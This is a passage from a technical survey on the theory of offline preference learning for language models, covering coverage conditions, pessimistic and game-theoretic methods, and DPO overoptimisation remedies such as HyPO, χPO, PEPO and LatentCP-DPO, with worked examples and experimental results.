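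The problem in which Zhu and colleagues show that the greedy policy keeps an expected gap of at least 0.1 has only four responses. Their example is abstract, but we can give its features a meaning. Let the first feature be a fabricated citation, with a true weight of −1, and the second a summary, with a true weight of 0.1. (A third feature, which no response has, makes the weights sum to zero.)

| Response | Fabricated citation | Summary | True reward |
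|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| a₂ | yes | no | −1 |
| a₃ | no | no | 0 |
| a₄ | no | yes | 0.1 |

The best response is a₄. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃.

That single comparison is the only evidence about fabricated citations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers a₂, the response with the citation, 27% of the time. When this happens, the likelihood rises with the citation's estimated weight θ̂₁, and the estimate is positive in at least 97% of those datasets, whatever the size of n. The exceptions are datasets in which a₁ wins nearly all of its comparisons with a₂, so that a large weight for the summary uses up the allowed length of θ. The estimated rewards of a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ are θ̂₁ + θ̂₂, θ̂₁, 0 and θ̂₂. A positive θ̂₁ therefore gives each response with a citation a higher estimated reward than the corresponding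 response without one, so the greedy policy chooses a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1.

The expected gap is thus at least 0.27 × 0.97, or about 0.26, for every dataset size n above 1. The theorem states a weaker lower bound of 0.1, and the published proof covers only n above 500.

More data do not help, because all the additional comparisons are between a₁ and a₂. With a million comparisons, the learner can estimate the value of a summary almost exactly but still has only one judgement about citations. This example requires the distribution of comparisons to change with n. If 1% of the comparisons were between a₂ and a₃ at every sample size, the learner would eventually detect that judges dislike fabricated citations, and the greedy policy would choose a₄.

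The pessimistic policy succeeds on the same data. With v = 0, the square root in its penalty is about 1 for a₄ and about √n for the two responses with citations. The error ε shrinks like 1/√n, so the penalty for a₄ goes to zero while the penalties for a₁ and a₂ stay large. No judge compared a₄ with anything, but it differs from a₃ only by the summary, and the comparisons between a₁ and a₂ measure the summary's effect.

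### General reward classes and the need for a baseline

The linear analysis doesn't extend easily to neural networks. When the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that does not vanish as n grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem. Zhan and colleagues (2023) avoid parameters and work with a general class of candidate reward functions, an approach similar to version-space pessimism.

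Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method. The learner keeps every reward function whose likelihood loss is close to the minimum. It then returns the policy with the highest value of

min [ J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref) ], where the minimum is over the remaining reward functions r

and J_r(π) is the expected reward of π according to r. The policy π_ref serves as a baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same kind of objective so that the learned policy is at least as good as π_ref, but comparisons give another reason for it.

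If a learner instead maximised the lowest J_r(π), the unknown level of the reward could mislead it. For example, suppose judges have often compared A with B but never with C, and two reward functions remain plausible.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward function | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Other candidate | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest reward | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest reward minus that of B | 1 | 0 | −5 |

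Both functions fit the data equally well because both give A a reward 1 higher than B's. Without a baseline, the learner chooses C, whose lowest reward is 2, and loses 6. The other candidate gives all three responses their lowest rewards only because its general level is lower. With B as the baseline, the level cancels and the learner chooses A.

The coverage coefficient needs a baseline for the same reason. If the coefficient compared the error in J_r(π*) with the error on the compared pairs, it would be infinite whenever the class contained both the true reward and the true reward plus a constant. Zhan and colleagues define it through the error in a difference:

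C_pair is the largest ratio, over reward functions r in the class, of the error in J_r(π*) − J_r(π_ref) to the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the compared pairs.

By the usual argument for pessimism, the gap is at most the amount by which the learner underestimates the comparator's advantage over π_ref. This is at most C_pair times the error on the data. For a class of |𝓡| reward functions that contains the true one,

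J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ C_pair·κ·√( log(|𝓡|/δ) / n ).

If both responses in each comparison are independent draws from π_ref, C_pair is at most √((C^π* − 1)/2), where C^π* is the average density ratio of the comparator. In the earlier example with C^π* = 25.5, this bound is 3.5. C_pair is zero if the comparator is π_ref itself. Other baselines would also remove the unknown level, but the data would have to show how the comparator differs from them. In the linear method, the vector v removes this level when it equals the baseline's average feature vector.

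### Preferences over whole trajectories

In robotics and games, judges often compare two complete trajectories. The learner then has to divide the credit for a win among many actions, and it may not know the transition probabilities. Zhan and colleagues' method handles unknown transitions by also keeping a set of plausible transition models. Kang and Oh point out that this requires solving three nested optimisation problems, over policies, rewards and transitions, which nobody can do for general function classes.

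Their own algorithm, Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO), replaces the set of plausible rewards with a penalty. It first fits a reward model r̂ by maximum likelihood. A policy and an adversarial reward function r then play a game. The policy tries to increase J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref), while the reward function tries to decrease it and pays λ times

E |[r(τ⁰) − r(τ¹)] − [r̂(τ⁰) − r̂(τ¹)]|,

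which is the average disagreement between r and r̂ about the difference in total reward between two trajectories τ⁰ and τ¹ from the data. Estimating this penalty requires no human labels, so the learner can use unlabelled trajectories for it.

An idealised version of the game shows why the penalty works. Suppose no trajectory is more than C times as likely under the comparator as under π_ref. An adversary that changes the reward function by an average disagreement of e can then lower the comparator's estimated advantage by at most C·e, and it incurs a penalty of λ·e. If λ is larger than C, the adversary gains nothing by lowering the comparator's estimated advantage. The gap is at most (C + λ) times the disagreement between r̂ and the true reward, and this disagreement shrinks like κ/√n.

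Kang and Oh find that using the increase in likelihood loss as the penalty, with a fixed weight, gives no statistical guarantee. The likelihood loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so small changes to the reward function would incur almost no penalty, and the adversary could keep lowering the comparator's value however large the dataset.

In the full algorithm, the learner also estimates the transition probabilities. It searches over value functions, each of which implies a reward function under the estimated transitions, and updates the policy gradually, as in PSPI. Kang and Oh prove that a finite number of records is enough to achieve any desired gap, under standard assumptions about the function classes and a bound on trajectory ratios. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, a neural-network version performs about as well as the best existing methods.

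Bounded trajectory ratios are a strong requirement because they can grow exponentially with the horizon, like the weights in importance sampling. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, from June 2026, replaces them with C_sa, the largest occupancy ratio of the comparator at any single step. Its result requires the total reward to be a sum of per-step rewards and the data to come from a policy that chooses actions from the current state alone. Under such a policy, given the state at a step, what happened before is independent of what happens after, so the data contain many combinations of beginnings and endings. Errors in the estimated rewards that cancelled in only some of these combinations would show up in the others.

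With one noisy total score per trajectory, the pessimistic algorithm in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* has a gap of order

H²·√( C_sa / n ),

ignoring logarithms. It assumes that the reward class contains the true rewards, and that Bellman completeness holds for every candidate reward function. A lower bound shows that the dependence on H and n is the best possible, even with one state per step, two actions and known transitions. The number of trajectories therefore grows like H⁴, compared with a lower bound of order H³ when the data include a reward for every step. With 20 steps, the additional factor is 20.

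For comparisons between trajectories, the leading term is the same up to constants that depend on the preference model. These constants may be large, because total rewards can differ by as much as H and the Bradley–Terry curve is almost flat at such differences. Treating the constants as fixed therefore understates how much a long horizon loosens the bound. The weaker coverage condition also helps little for language models, because different responses share so few states.

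The result depends on the total being a sum. Suppose instead that a trajectory succeeds only if every step is correct, as in a mathematical proof. For this case, the same analysis gives problems with deterministic transitions and C_sa ≤ 2 in which any algorithm needs about 2^(H−2) trajectories to get an expected gap below 1/8. That is about 260,000 trajectories for 20 steps and 270 billion for 40. Each correct step appears in about half the trajectories, but almost no trajectory contains all of them, and a failed trajectory doesn't show which step was wrong.

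### Preferences that no reward function explains

All these results assume that the preferences come from a reward function. Suppose that three equally large groups of judges rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each group is consistent, but a randomly chosen judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. No reward function can produce this cycle, because A would need a higher reward than itself.

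There is then no best response, but we can ask for a policy that no other policy beats. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the probability that a response from π₁ wins against a response from π₂. The minimax winner is the policy π with the highest value of

min J(π, π′), where the minimum is over all opponents π′.

In the example, a policy that always gives A beats C only a third of the time. A policy that chooses each response with probability 1/3 wins half the time against every opponent, so it is the minimax winner. It is also an equilibrium strategy of a zero-sum game in which two players each submit a response and the judge picks the winner.

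The duality gap takes the place of the suboptimality gap. For a pair of policies, it is

DualGap(π₁, π₂) = max J(π′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π′),

where the maximum and the minimum are over π′. It is zero if neither player can gain by changing policy. If both players always give A, the duality gap is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If the payoff were a difference in expected reward instead of a win probability, the duality gap of a policy playing itself would be exactly twice its suboptimality gap.

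With a reward function, data that cover a good policy are enough for an algorithm to compete with that policy. Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that such coverage is not enough for general preferences. In some problems, every algorithm has a duality gap that does not shrink as the number of comparisons grows, even if the data cover the minimax winner well.

To see the difficulty, suppose judges have compared only A with B, and each won half the time. The table gives the true win probabilities in two versions of the problem.

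| Comparison | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 50% |
| A against C | 75% | 0% |
| B against C | 0% | 75% |

Always giving A is a minimax winner in version 1, and always giving B is one in version 2. A and B each make up half of the data, so the coverage coefficient is 2 in both versions. The data look the same in both, so the learner can't tell which version is true. A policy that chooses A or B by coin toss wins 37.5% of the time against C. Always giving C wins 25% of the time against A in version 1 and against B in version 2. The best compromise is to give each response a third of the time, which wins only about 42% of the time against the strongest opponent. Any algorithm therefore has a duality gap of at least 1/6 in one of the versions.

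If a reward function explained these preferences, A and B would have equal rewards, and the learner could safely choose either when competing with the other. Without such a reward function, the value of A depends on the opponent, so the learner has to know how A does against responses that the comparator never gives.

The stronger condition, unilateral coverage, requires the data to cover every pair of policies in which one player uses the equilibrium policy and the other uses any policy. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, credit Cui and Du (2022) with showing that this condition is necessary for offline learning in two-player zero-sum games. Unilateral coverage is still weaker than coverage of every pair of policies.

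### Games with a KL penalty

Zhang and colleagues study a version of the game in which each player also pays β times its KL divergence from π_ref. Their learner fits the payoff function by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the estimated game, without any pessimism. With unilateral coverage, the duality gap of the penalised game is at most of order

(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni · log(|𝓖|/δ) / n,

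where C_uni is the unilateral coverage coefficient and 𝓖 is a class of payoff functions that contains the true one. An earlier pessimistic method by Ye and colleagues (2024) achieved only 1/√n under the same kind of coverage. The payoff can be the win probability itself, so the learner does not have to convert probabilities into rewards, and the exponential factor κ disappears.

The faster rate comes from the penalty, which makes each player's best response change smoothly with the estimated payoffs. A player therefore loses only about e² from a payoff error of size e, and the squared error of least squares is of order 1/n. Pessimism is unnecessary because the payoffs of a zero-sum game are antisymmetric. In the proof, the errors involving only the two players' departures from equilibrium cancel, which leaves the errors for one player's departure at a time, and unilateral coverage controls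 these.

Solving for the equilibrium directly may take a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also let the two policies improve against each other for T rounds. This adds an error of order 1/(β√T).

The penalty and the coverage condition can both make the bound loose. The factor 1/β + 1/β³ is 2 when β = 1, about 1,000 when β = 0.1 and about a million when β = 0.01. Unilateral coverage includes opponents that always give the rarest response π_ref can produce. If the payoff class treats responses as unrelated, C_uni is at least 1 divided by that response's probability in the data, which is extremely large for text. The bound is useful only if the payoff depends on features that many responses share.

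Unilateral coverage is also hard to check, because it depends on an equilibrium that the learner doesn't know. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, replace that equilibrium with π_ref, so the data must cover the cases in which one player uses any policy and the others use their reference policies. Chen and Zhang allow m players whose interests need not be opposed, and again obtain a 1/n rate for a Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently and none can gain by changing policy alone.

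The bound includes a factor of e^(m/β), where m is the number of players, to account for the distance between the reference policies and the equilibrium. With two players, this factor is about 7 when β = 1 and about 500 million when β = 0.1. The method assumes that the learner can compute a Nash equilibrium, which is often intractable with many players. For a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate their choices, Chen and Zhang give a practical algorithm whose error after T rounds is of order 1/√n + 1/T.

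## Direct preference optimisation and overoptimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons, does not estimate uncertainty. This makes it much easier to run than the pessimistic methods, but it often overoptimises, meaning that the responses get worse while the training objective keeps improving. This may be because the comparisons contain too little information to do better, or because DPO uses them poorly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, attribute much of the problem to the algorithm and propose a one-line change to it.

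### The reward inside the policy

Let π_r be the policy that is optimal for a reward function r under the KL penalty. Taking logarithms in the formula for π_r and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of π_r sum to 1. The last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, so each policy π has an implicit reward, r_π(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). DPO searches a class of policies Π for the one whose implicit reward best explains the comparisons. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, with the implicit rewards of the available policies as the candidate reward functions. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of a response raises its implicit reward by 0.07. To express a difference of 1 between two responses, the policy must change their relative probability by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

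Each policy is also optimal for its own implicit reward. If r̂ is the implicit reward of π̂, then every policy π satisfies

E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = −β·KL(π‖π̂),

which reaches its maximum of zero at π = π̂. We can therefore analyse DPO as if it had fitted r̂ first and then maximised the regularised objective exactly.

### Why the learned policy's coverage enters the bound

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of r̂ in the difference in reward between two responses from π_ref. Maximum likelihood makes ε small when there are enough comparisons. For another policy π, the error in its estimated advantage over π_ref is at most √C^π·ε, where C^π is the average density ratio. Since π̂ maximises the regularised estimate, the three-part decomposition of the gap gives

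J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C^π*·ε + β·KL(π*‖π_ref) + √C^π̂·ε − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref).

The last two terms determine whether DPO overoptimises. The learner may overestimate the value of its own policy by √C^π̂·ε, and the KL penalty has to offset this. But the coefficient C^π̂ grows in proportion to the density ratio, while the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio.

Suppose that π_ref gives a certain response once in 10,000 times. Its true reward is 0.3 below that of every other response, but its estimated reward is 0.7 above theirs. Because the response is rare, this error of 1 makes ε only about 0.014. With β = 0.05, the penalty for always giving the response is 0.05 × ln 10,000, or about 0.46, which is less than the estimated gain of 0.7. The DPO policy therefore gives the response 99% of the time and loses about 0.3 in true reward.

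As in the earlier all-policy bound, a general guarantee has to replace C^π̂ with the largest coefficient in Π, even when the data cover the comparator well. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-regularised optimum can produce a response up to e^(R/β) times as often as π_ref does. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, this factor is about 485 million.

### Fixed comparisons and fresh samples

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with the standard RLHF pipeline. They call the pipeline online RLHF because the policy trains on its own fresh responses, although it uses no new human judgements. Song and colleagues show that the two methods need different coverage, even though earlier work often treated them as equivalent because both start from the same objective and comparisons. They bound the regularised gap, which includes the KL penalty.

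The difference arises from responses that never appear in the data. Suppose π_ref gives y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. If a policy moves half the probability of each of y₁ and y₂ to y₃, the ratio between y₁ and y₂ stays the same, and so does the DPO loss. Song and colleagues show that the problem remains even if DPO learns the level of the rewards on y₁ and y₂, which comparisons cannot reveal, as well as the difference between them. If the implicit rewards of both responses are 0.01 too low and β = 0.1, the policy gives each of them e^(−0.1) times its optimal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to y₃. Since π_ref never gives y₃, the KL divergence is infinite and the regularised objective is −∞.

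This infinite loss comes entirely from the penalty. In expected reward, the policy loses at most 9.5% of the reward range. A real language model gives every response some probability, and if π_ref gave y₃ a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the penalty would be about 1.1. But this calculation assumes that DPO is also given the level. With comparisons alone, DPO could give y₃ any share of the probability.

DPO has a guarantee under global coverage, which means that no policy gives any response more than C_glo times as often as π_ref does. DPO's regularised gap is then at most of order C_glo times the root-mean-square reward error. For text, C_glo is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response under π_ref, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

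For online RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′. The trained policy must score at least as well as π_ref on the estimated objective, and π_ref has zero KL penalty, so KL(π̂‖π_ref) is at most 2R′/β. The data therefore need to cover only the policies within this KL divergence of π_ref. The regularised gap is again at most of order the reward error times a coverage coefficient, which here is the largest density ratio among those policies.

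The local coefficient is never larger than C_glo, but it can still be very large. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, the permitted KL divergence is 40. A policy that always gives the same response satisfies this limit if π_ref gives that response with probability e⁻⁴⁰, and its density ratio is then above 10¹⁷. Song and colleagues acknowledge that density ratios can be this large even when the KL divergence is bounded. They conjecture that coverage of the comparator alone is not enough for online RLHF with a KL penalty.

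The separation also depends on limiting the reward model's outputs. If the reward model could give y₃ an arbitrarily high score, online RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. Developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, but DPO's implicit reward has no equally natural limit.

### Hybrid preference optimisation

If DPO could discard every policy with a KL divergence above 2R′/β, it would have the same guarantee as online RLHF. Song and colleagues use this observation to derive hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which approximates the restriction with a penalty. Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons and adds λ times an estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) from responses newly sampled from the model. HyPO needs no labels for these responses and no reward model.

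Song and colleagues used DPO and HyPO to train two sizes of the Pythia language model for one epoch on the TL;DR task, in which a model summarises Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate was 42.2% with DPO and 46.4% with HyPO, and the KL divergence from π_ref was 44.9 with DPO and 27.1 with HyPO. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rates were 44.4% and 50.5%, and the divergences were 69.0 and 49.0. Each result is the mean of three runs. The smaller model's win rates had a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points between runs, so the difference between them is uncertain.

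The results for general chat were mixed. Song and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% for the original model to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On summarisation, HyPO's win rate was still below that of online RLHF. Song and colleagues suggest that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of a separate reward model, which might also generalise better.

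### A penalty that matches the error

Huang and colleagues keep the single-stage training of DPO but change the penalty. Their method, χPO, is based on the objective

J(π) − β·[½χ²(π‖π_ref) + KL(π‖π_ref)].

The χ²-divergence is the natural penalty because C^π = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref), and the error in a policy's estimated advantage is at most √C^π·ε. The penalty therefore grows with C^π, which limits how well the reward estimate transfers from π_ref to π.

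At the optimum of this objective, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot increase it. The following quantity must therefore be the same for all responses to a prompt:

r(x, y) − β·φ(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), with φ(z) = z + log z.

The function φ is called the link function. For the KL penalty alone, it would be log z, which gives DPO. χPO replaces the logarithm with φ and minimises the average of

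−log σ( β·φ(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·φ(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

after clipping the difference inside σ to the range of plausible rewards. The logarithm in φ is there for a technical reason. With the χ²-penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then fails. The KL term keeps every probability positive, and any weight on it between 0 and 1 leads to the same guarantee.

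For large density ratios, φ(z) is close to z, so the density ratio grows roughly linearly with the estimated reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as π_ref does. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, this limit is 21, compared with 485 million for the KL penalty. In the example with the overestimated rare response, χPO raises its probability from 0.01% to about 0.12%, while DPO raises it to 99%.

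### Bias and overoptimisation

The proof of the χPO guarantee follows the earlier decomposition. A policy trained with χPO is also optimal for its own implicit reward, now under the new penalty. Its possible overestimate, minus the χ²-penalty, satisfies

√C^π̂·ε − (β/2)·(C^π̂ − 1) ≤ ε²/(2β) + β/2.

This holds for every value of C^π̂, so the learned policy's coverage disappears from the bound. For all comparators π* at once, with probability at least 1 − δ,

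J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ √C^π*·ε + β·C^π* + ε²/β, with ε = V·e^(2R)·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, and V limits the differences in implicit reward that policies in Π can produce. Huang and colleagues call β·C^π* the bias because it measures how far the penalty keeps the policy from a good comparator. They call ε²/β the overoptimisation error because it grows when the penalty is too weak to offset errors in the reward.

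Suppose ε = 0.01 and C^π* = 25. With β = 0.002, each of the three terms is 0.05. Raising β to 0.02 increases the bias to 0.5, and lowering it to 0.0002 increases the overoptimisation error to 0.5. The best β is ε/√C^π*, which makes the bound of order √C^π*·ε. A developer who doesn't know C^π* can set β = ε instead, but the bound is then of order C^π*·ε, or 0.25 in this example.

χPO thus has a bound on the ordinary gap, without a KL penalty, that requires only coverage of the comparator. The theorem assumes that the comparisons are between responses from π_ref and that Π contains the best policy for the new objective. (Such restrictions on the model class are a separate problem for real language models.) The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, like κ in the earlier bounds. For whole responses, C^π* can also be enormous, so the guarantee is useful mainly for comparators that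 reweight the responses of π_ref moderately.

Huang and colleagues also show that fitting a separate reward model and maximising its estimated reward with a slightly smoothed χ²-penalty gives a similar guarantee, without the factor V. For preferences that no reward function can represent, they repeat a χPO update against the current policy. The resulting duality gap is small if the data cover a nearly optimal reply to the learned policy, a weaker requirement than unilateral coverage.

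### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues compare DPO and χPO on a single prompt with four responses. Response a₀ has probability 1/2 under π_ref and a known reward of 0.5. Responses a₁ and a₂ each have probability 1/(2n) under π_ref, where n is the number of comparisons. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. The last response, a₃, has a reward of 0.

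With n = 100, about 13% of datasets contain neither a₁ nor a₂. Both possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, so a tie-break can select the wrong one. The table shows the results for this case with β = 0.1.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Estimated reward | Probability under DPO | Probability under χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
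| a₁ | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| a₂ | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| a₃ | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

The policy that always gives a₁ has a coverage coefficient of 200, so no method could reliably find a₁ from these data. The policy that always gives a₀ has a coefficient of only 2, yet DPO falls short of it by about 0.30, compared with about 0.03 for χPO. Both methods use the same wrong reward estimate and differ only in how strongly it affects their policies.

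A stronger penalty reduces DPO's loss to about 0.08 at this n, with the best β near 0.2. At that β, the policy still gives a₂ about 10% of the time and, because of the penalty, also gives a₃ about 7% of the time. χPO's loss is about 0.02 at its best β, which is near 0.07.

To rule out every choice of β, Huang and colleagues use a harder construction with a second prompt. On this prompt, a₀ has a small positive reward, about 0.075 for n = 100, and the other responses have zero reward. A large β penalty stops the policy from moving towards a₀, while a small one lets it overoptimise on the original prompt. At every β, DPO has a loss of at least order 1/log n with some fixed probability, whereas χPO with β proportional to 1/√n has a loss of order 1/√n. The proven lower bound for large β is about 0.009 at n = 100 and 0.003 at n = 1,000,000, so the theorem mainly shows that DPO improves slowly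 with more data.

In this example, DPO lowers the probability of both responses that appear in the data, a₀ and a₃. Developers often see preferred and rejected responses both become less likely during training. Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable. If the reward is linear in known features and the data cover those features, the comparisons can be enough to identify an unseen response as the best one, and DPO then shifts probability towards it. In this example, though, the probability goes to a₂ because of a tie-break. Whether DPO has overoptimised depends on which responses gain probability, so a fall in the probability of preferred responses is not enough to diagnose it.

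### χPO on a summarisation task

Huang and colleagues also tested χPO on TL;DR, starting from a fine-tuned Pythia model with one billion parameters and about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the summaries for 512 prompts against the responses in the fine-tuning dataset, in random order. The table gives average win rates over three runs, with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
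| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO performed about equally well. DPO deteriorated with longer training and collapsed when β was ten times smaller. χPO was much more robust, though its win rate also fell after four epochs at β = 0.05. The experiment supports the claim that χPO is less sensitive to these settings, but not the claim that its best model is much better than DPO's.

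The comparison also favours χPO slightly. χPO's density ratios sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used the more general link z^a + γ·log z and searched over two values each of a and γ. DPO had no corresponding search. In their list of settings, only one of the six χPO rows seems to use z + log z itself, and the others use a = ¼. They say this softer penalty also has a single-policy guarantee, but with a slower rate, and they don't write out the proof.

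### Adding a supervised loss

Another remedy adds a supervised loss to the DPO loss, which trains the model to keep giving responses from π_ref or, in practice, the preferred responses in the dataset. Several groups proposed this method in 2024, including Liu et al. and Cen et al. (*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*). It is popular partly because it is easy to implement.

The supervised loss comes from a pessimistic objective. Let L(r) be the maximum-likelihood loss of reward function r on the comparisons. The learner looks for the policy with the highest value of

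min { α·[J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r) },

where the minimum is over reward functions and α sets the degree of pessimism. Liu et al. (2024) prove a single-policy guarantee for this objective. It is hard to optimise directly, so they exchange the order of the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed r, the best policy is then π_r, and the expression in square brackets becomes

−β·E_ref[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

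which is a supervised loss on responses from π_ref.

The exchange is valid if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Huang and colleagues object that language models don't satisfy this condition, since the average of two neural networks is generally not a network of the same design. Their example with four responses shows why convexity matters. The two candidate reward functions are mirror images, so their policies have the same supervised loss when the data contain neither a₁ nor a₂. The loss therefore can't help the learner choose between them, and at β = 0.1 the learner can still lose 0.30.

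Suppose the class also contains the average of the two functions, which gives a₁ and a₂ a reward of 0.5 each. This average fits the data equally well and has a lower supervised loss, so the learner chooses it, picks a₀ about 97% of the time, and loses only about 0.003.

The harder two-prompt construction also applies to DPO with a supervised loss, at every α and β, so this method has no general single-policy guarantee without convexity. It is less clear whether the same failure happens in a large language model, because the construction allows only two reward functions, while a large network may be flexible enough to represent something close to their average.

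Researchers also disagree about what the existing proofs establish. Huang and colleagues describe the result of Cen et al. as a single-policy guarantee for linear models, where convexity holds. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bound in that result still contains an all-policy factor.

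### Taking the minimum over an ensemble

χPO assumes that π_ref generated the responses in the dataset, and the supervised method of Liu et al. (2024) assumes access to a policy that the data cover well. Barla and colleagues argue that developers often can't meet these conditions. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

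Their method, PEPO, estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models. It works as follows:

1. It splits the comparisons into L equal parts.
2. It trains a separate model π₁, …, π_L on each part, with a DPO loss that slightly shrinks the differences in implicit reward. In the theoretical version, a response that won three out of three comparisons counts as if it had won three out of five.
3. It gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest value of π_ℓ(y|x)·e^(−ζ_ℓ(x)) over the models. The correction ζ_ℓ(x) puts their implicit rewards on a common level.

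The third step is equivalent to finding the best KL-regularised policy for the lowest implicit reward across the models. A bad response gets a high probability only if all the models overestimate its reward.

Suppose two models give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and ignore the correction. The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to about 71%, 14% and 14%. To sample from this policy, PEPO draws a response from one model and keeps it with a probability equal to the minimum for that response divided by the model's probability for it. Here it keeps 70% of the draws. When the models disagree more, it discards more draws and takes longer to answer.

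Barla and colleagues bound the regularised gap, and their bound requires only coverage of the comparator by whatever distribution produced the data. Up to logarithms and polynomial factors in R, it is of order

√( C*·e^R·|X|·|A|² / n ),

where |X| is the number of prompts, |A| is the number of responses, and C* is the comparator's average density ratio relative to the data. (With a strong penalty, the bound can shrink as 1/n.) The learner needs to know neither the data distribution nor C*.

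However, the theorem treats every prompt and response separately. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the factor |A|² makes the bound meaningless for text. The recommended number of models is about 3.5·log(|X||A|²/δ), which would be more than 7,500 for responses of this length, but Barla and colleagues used two or three in most of their experiments. They leave open whether a similar method can have a guarantee for general policy classes when the data distribution is unknown.

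PEPO did well in practice. Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, using each method's best epoch.

| Model | PEPO (%) | χPO (%) | DPO with supervised loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once L was large enough. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not solve the problem, because that loss predicted response quality poorly. The theorem doesn't cover the version of PEPO used in these experiments, a faster one that takes the minimum at each token instead of over whole responses. PEPO also returns an ensemble instead of a single model, so developers can't easily train its output further.

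### Uncertainty sets from conformal prediction

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to build sets of outcomes that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, even if the underlying model is poor. Conformal prediction assumes that the held-out and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

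LatentCP-DPO divides the labelled comparisons into two parts. It trains an ordinary DPO model, the pilot, on one part and uses the other to measure how often the judges make choices to which the pilot assigned low probability. For a new pair of responses, the prediction set contains every outcome to which the pilot assigns a high enough probability. The set might contain only a win for the first response, or both outcomes. It omits the judge's actual choice with probability at most γ.

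The method then converts these sets into limits on the hidden reward difference. If a set contains only a win for the first response, that response must win with probability at least 1 − γ/α, where α is the allowed error rate for the reward differences. LatentCP-DPO then trains a new policy on response pairs without human labels, maximising the worst-case expected log-likelihood within these limits.

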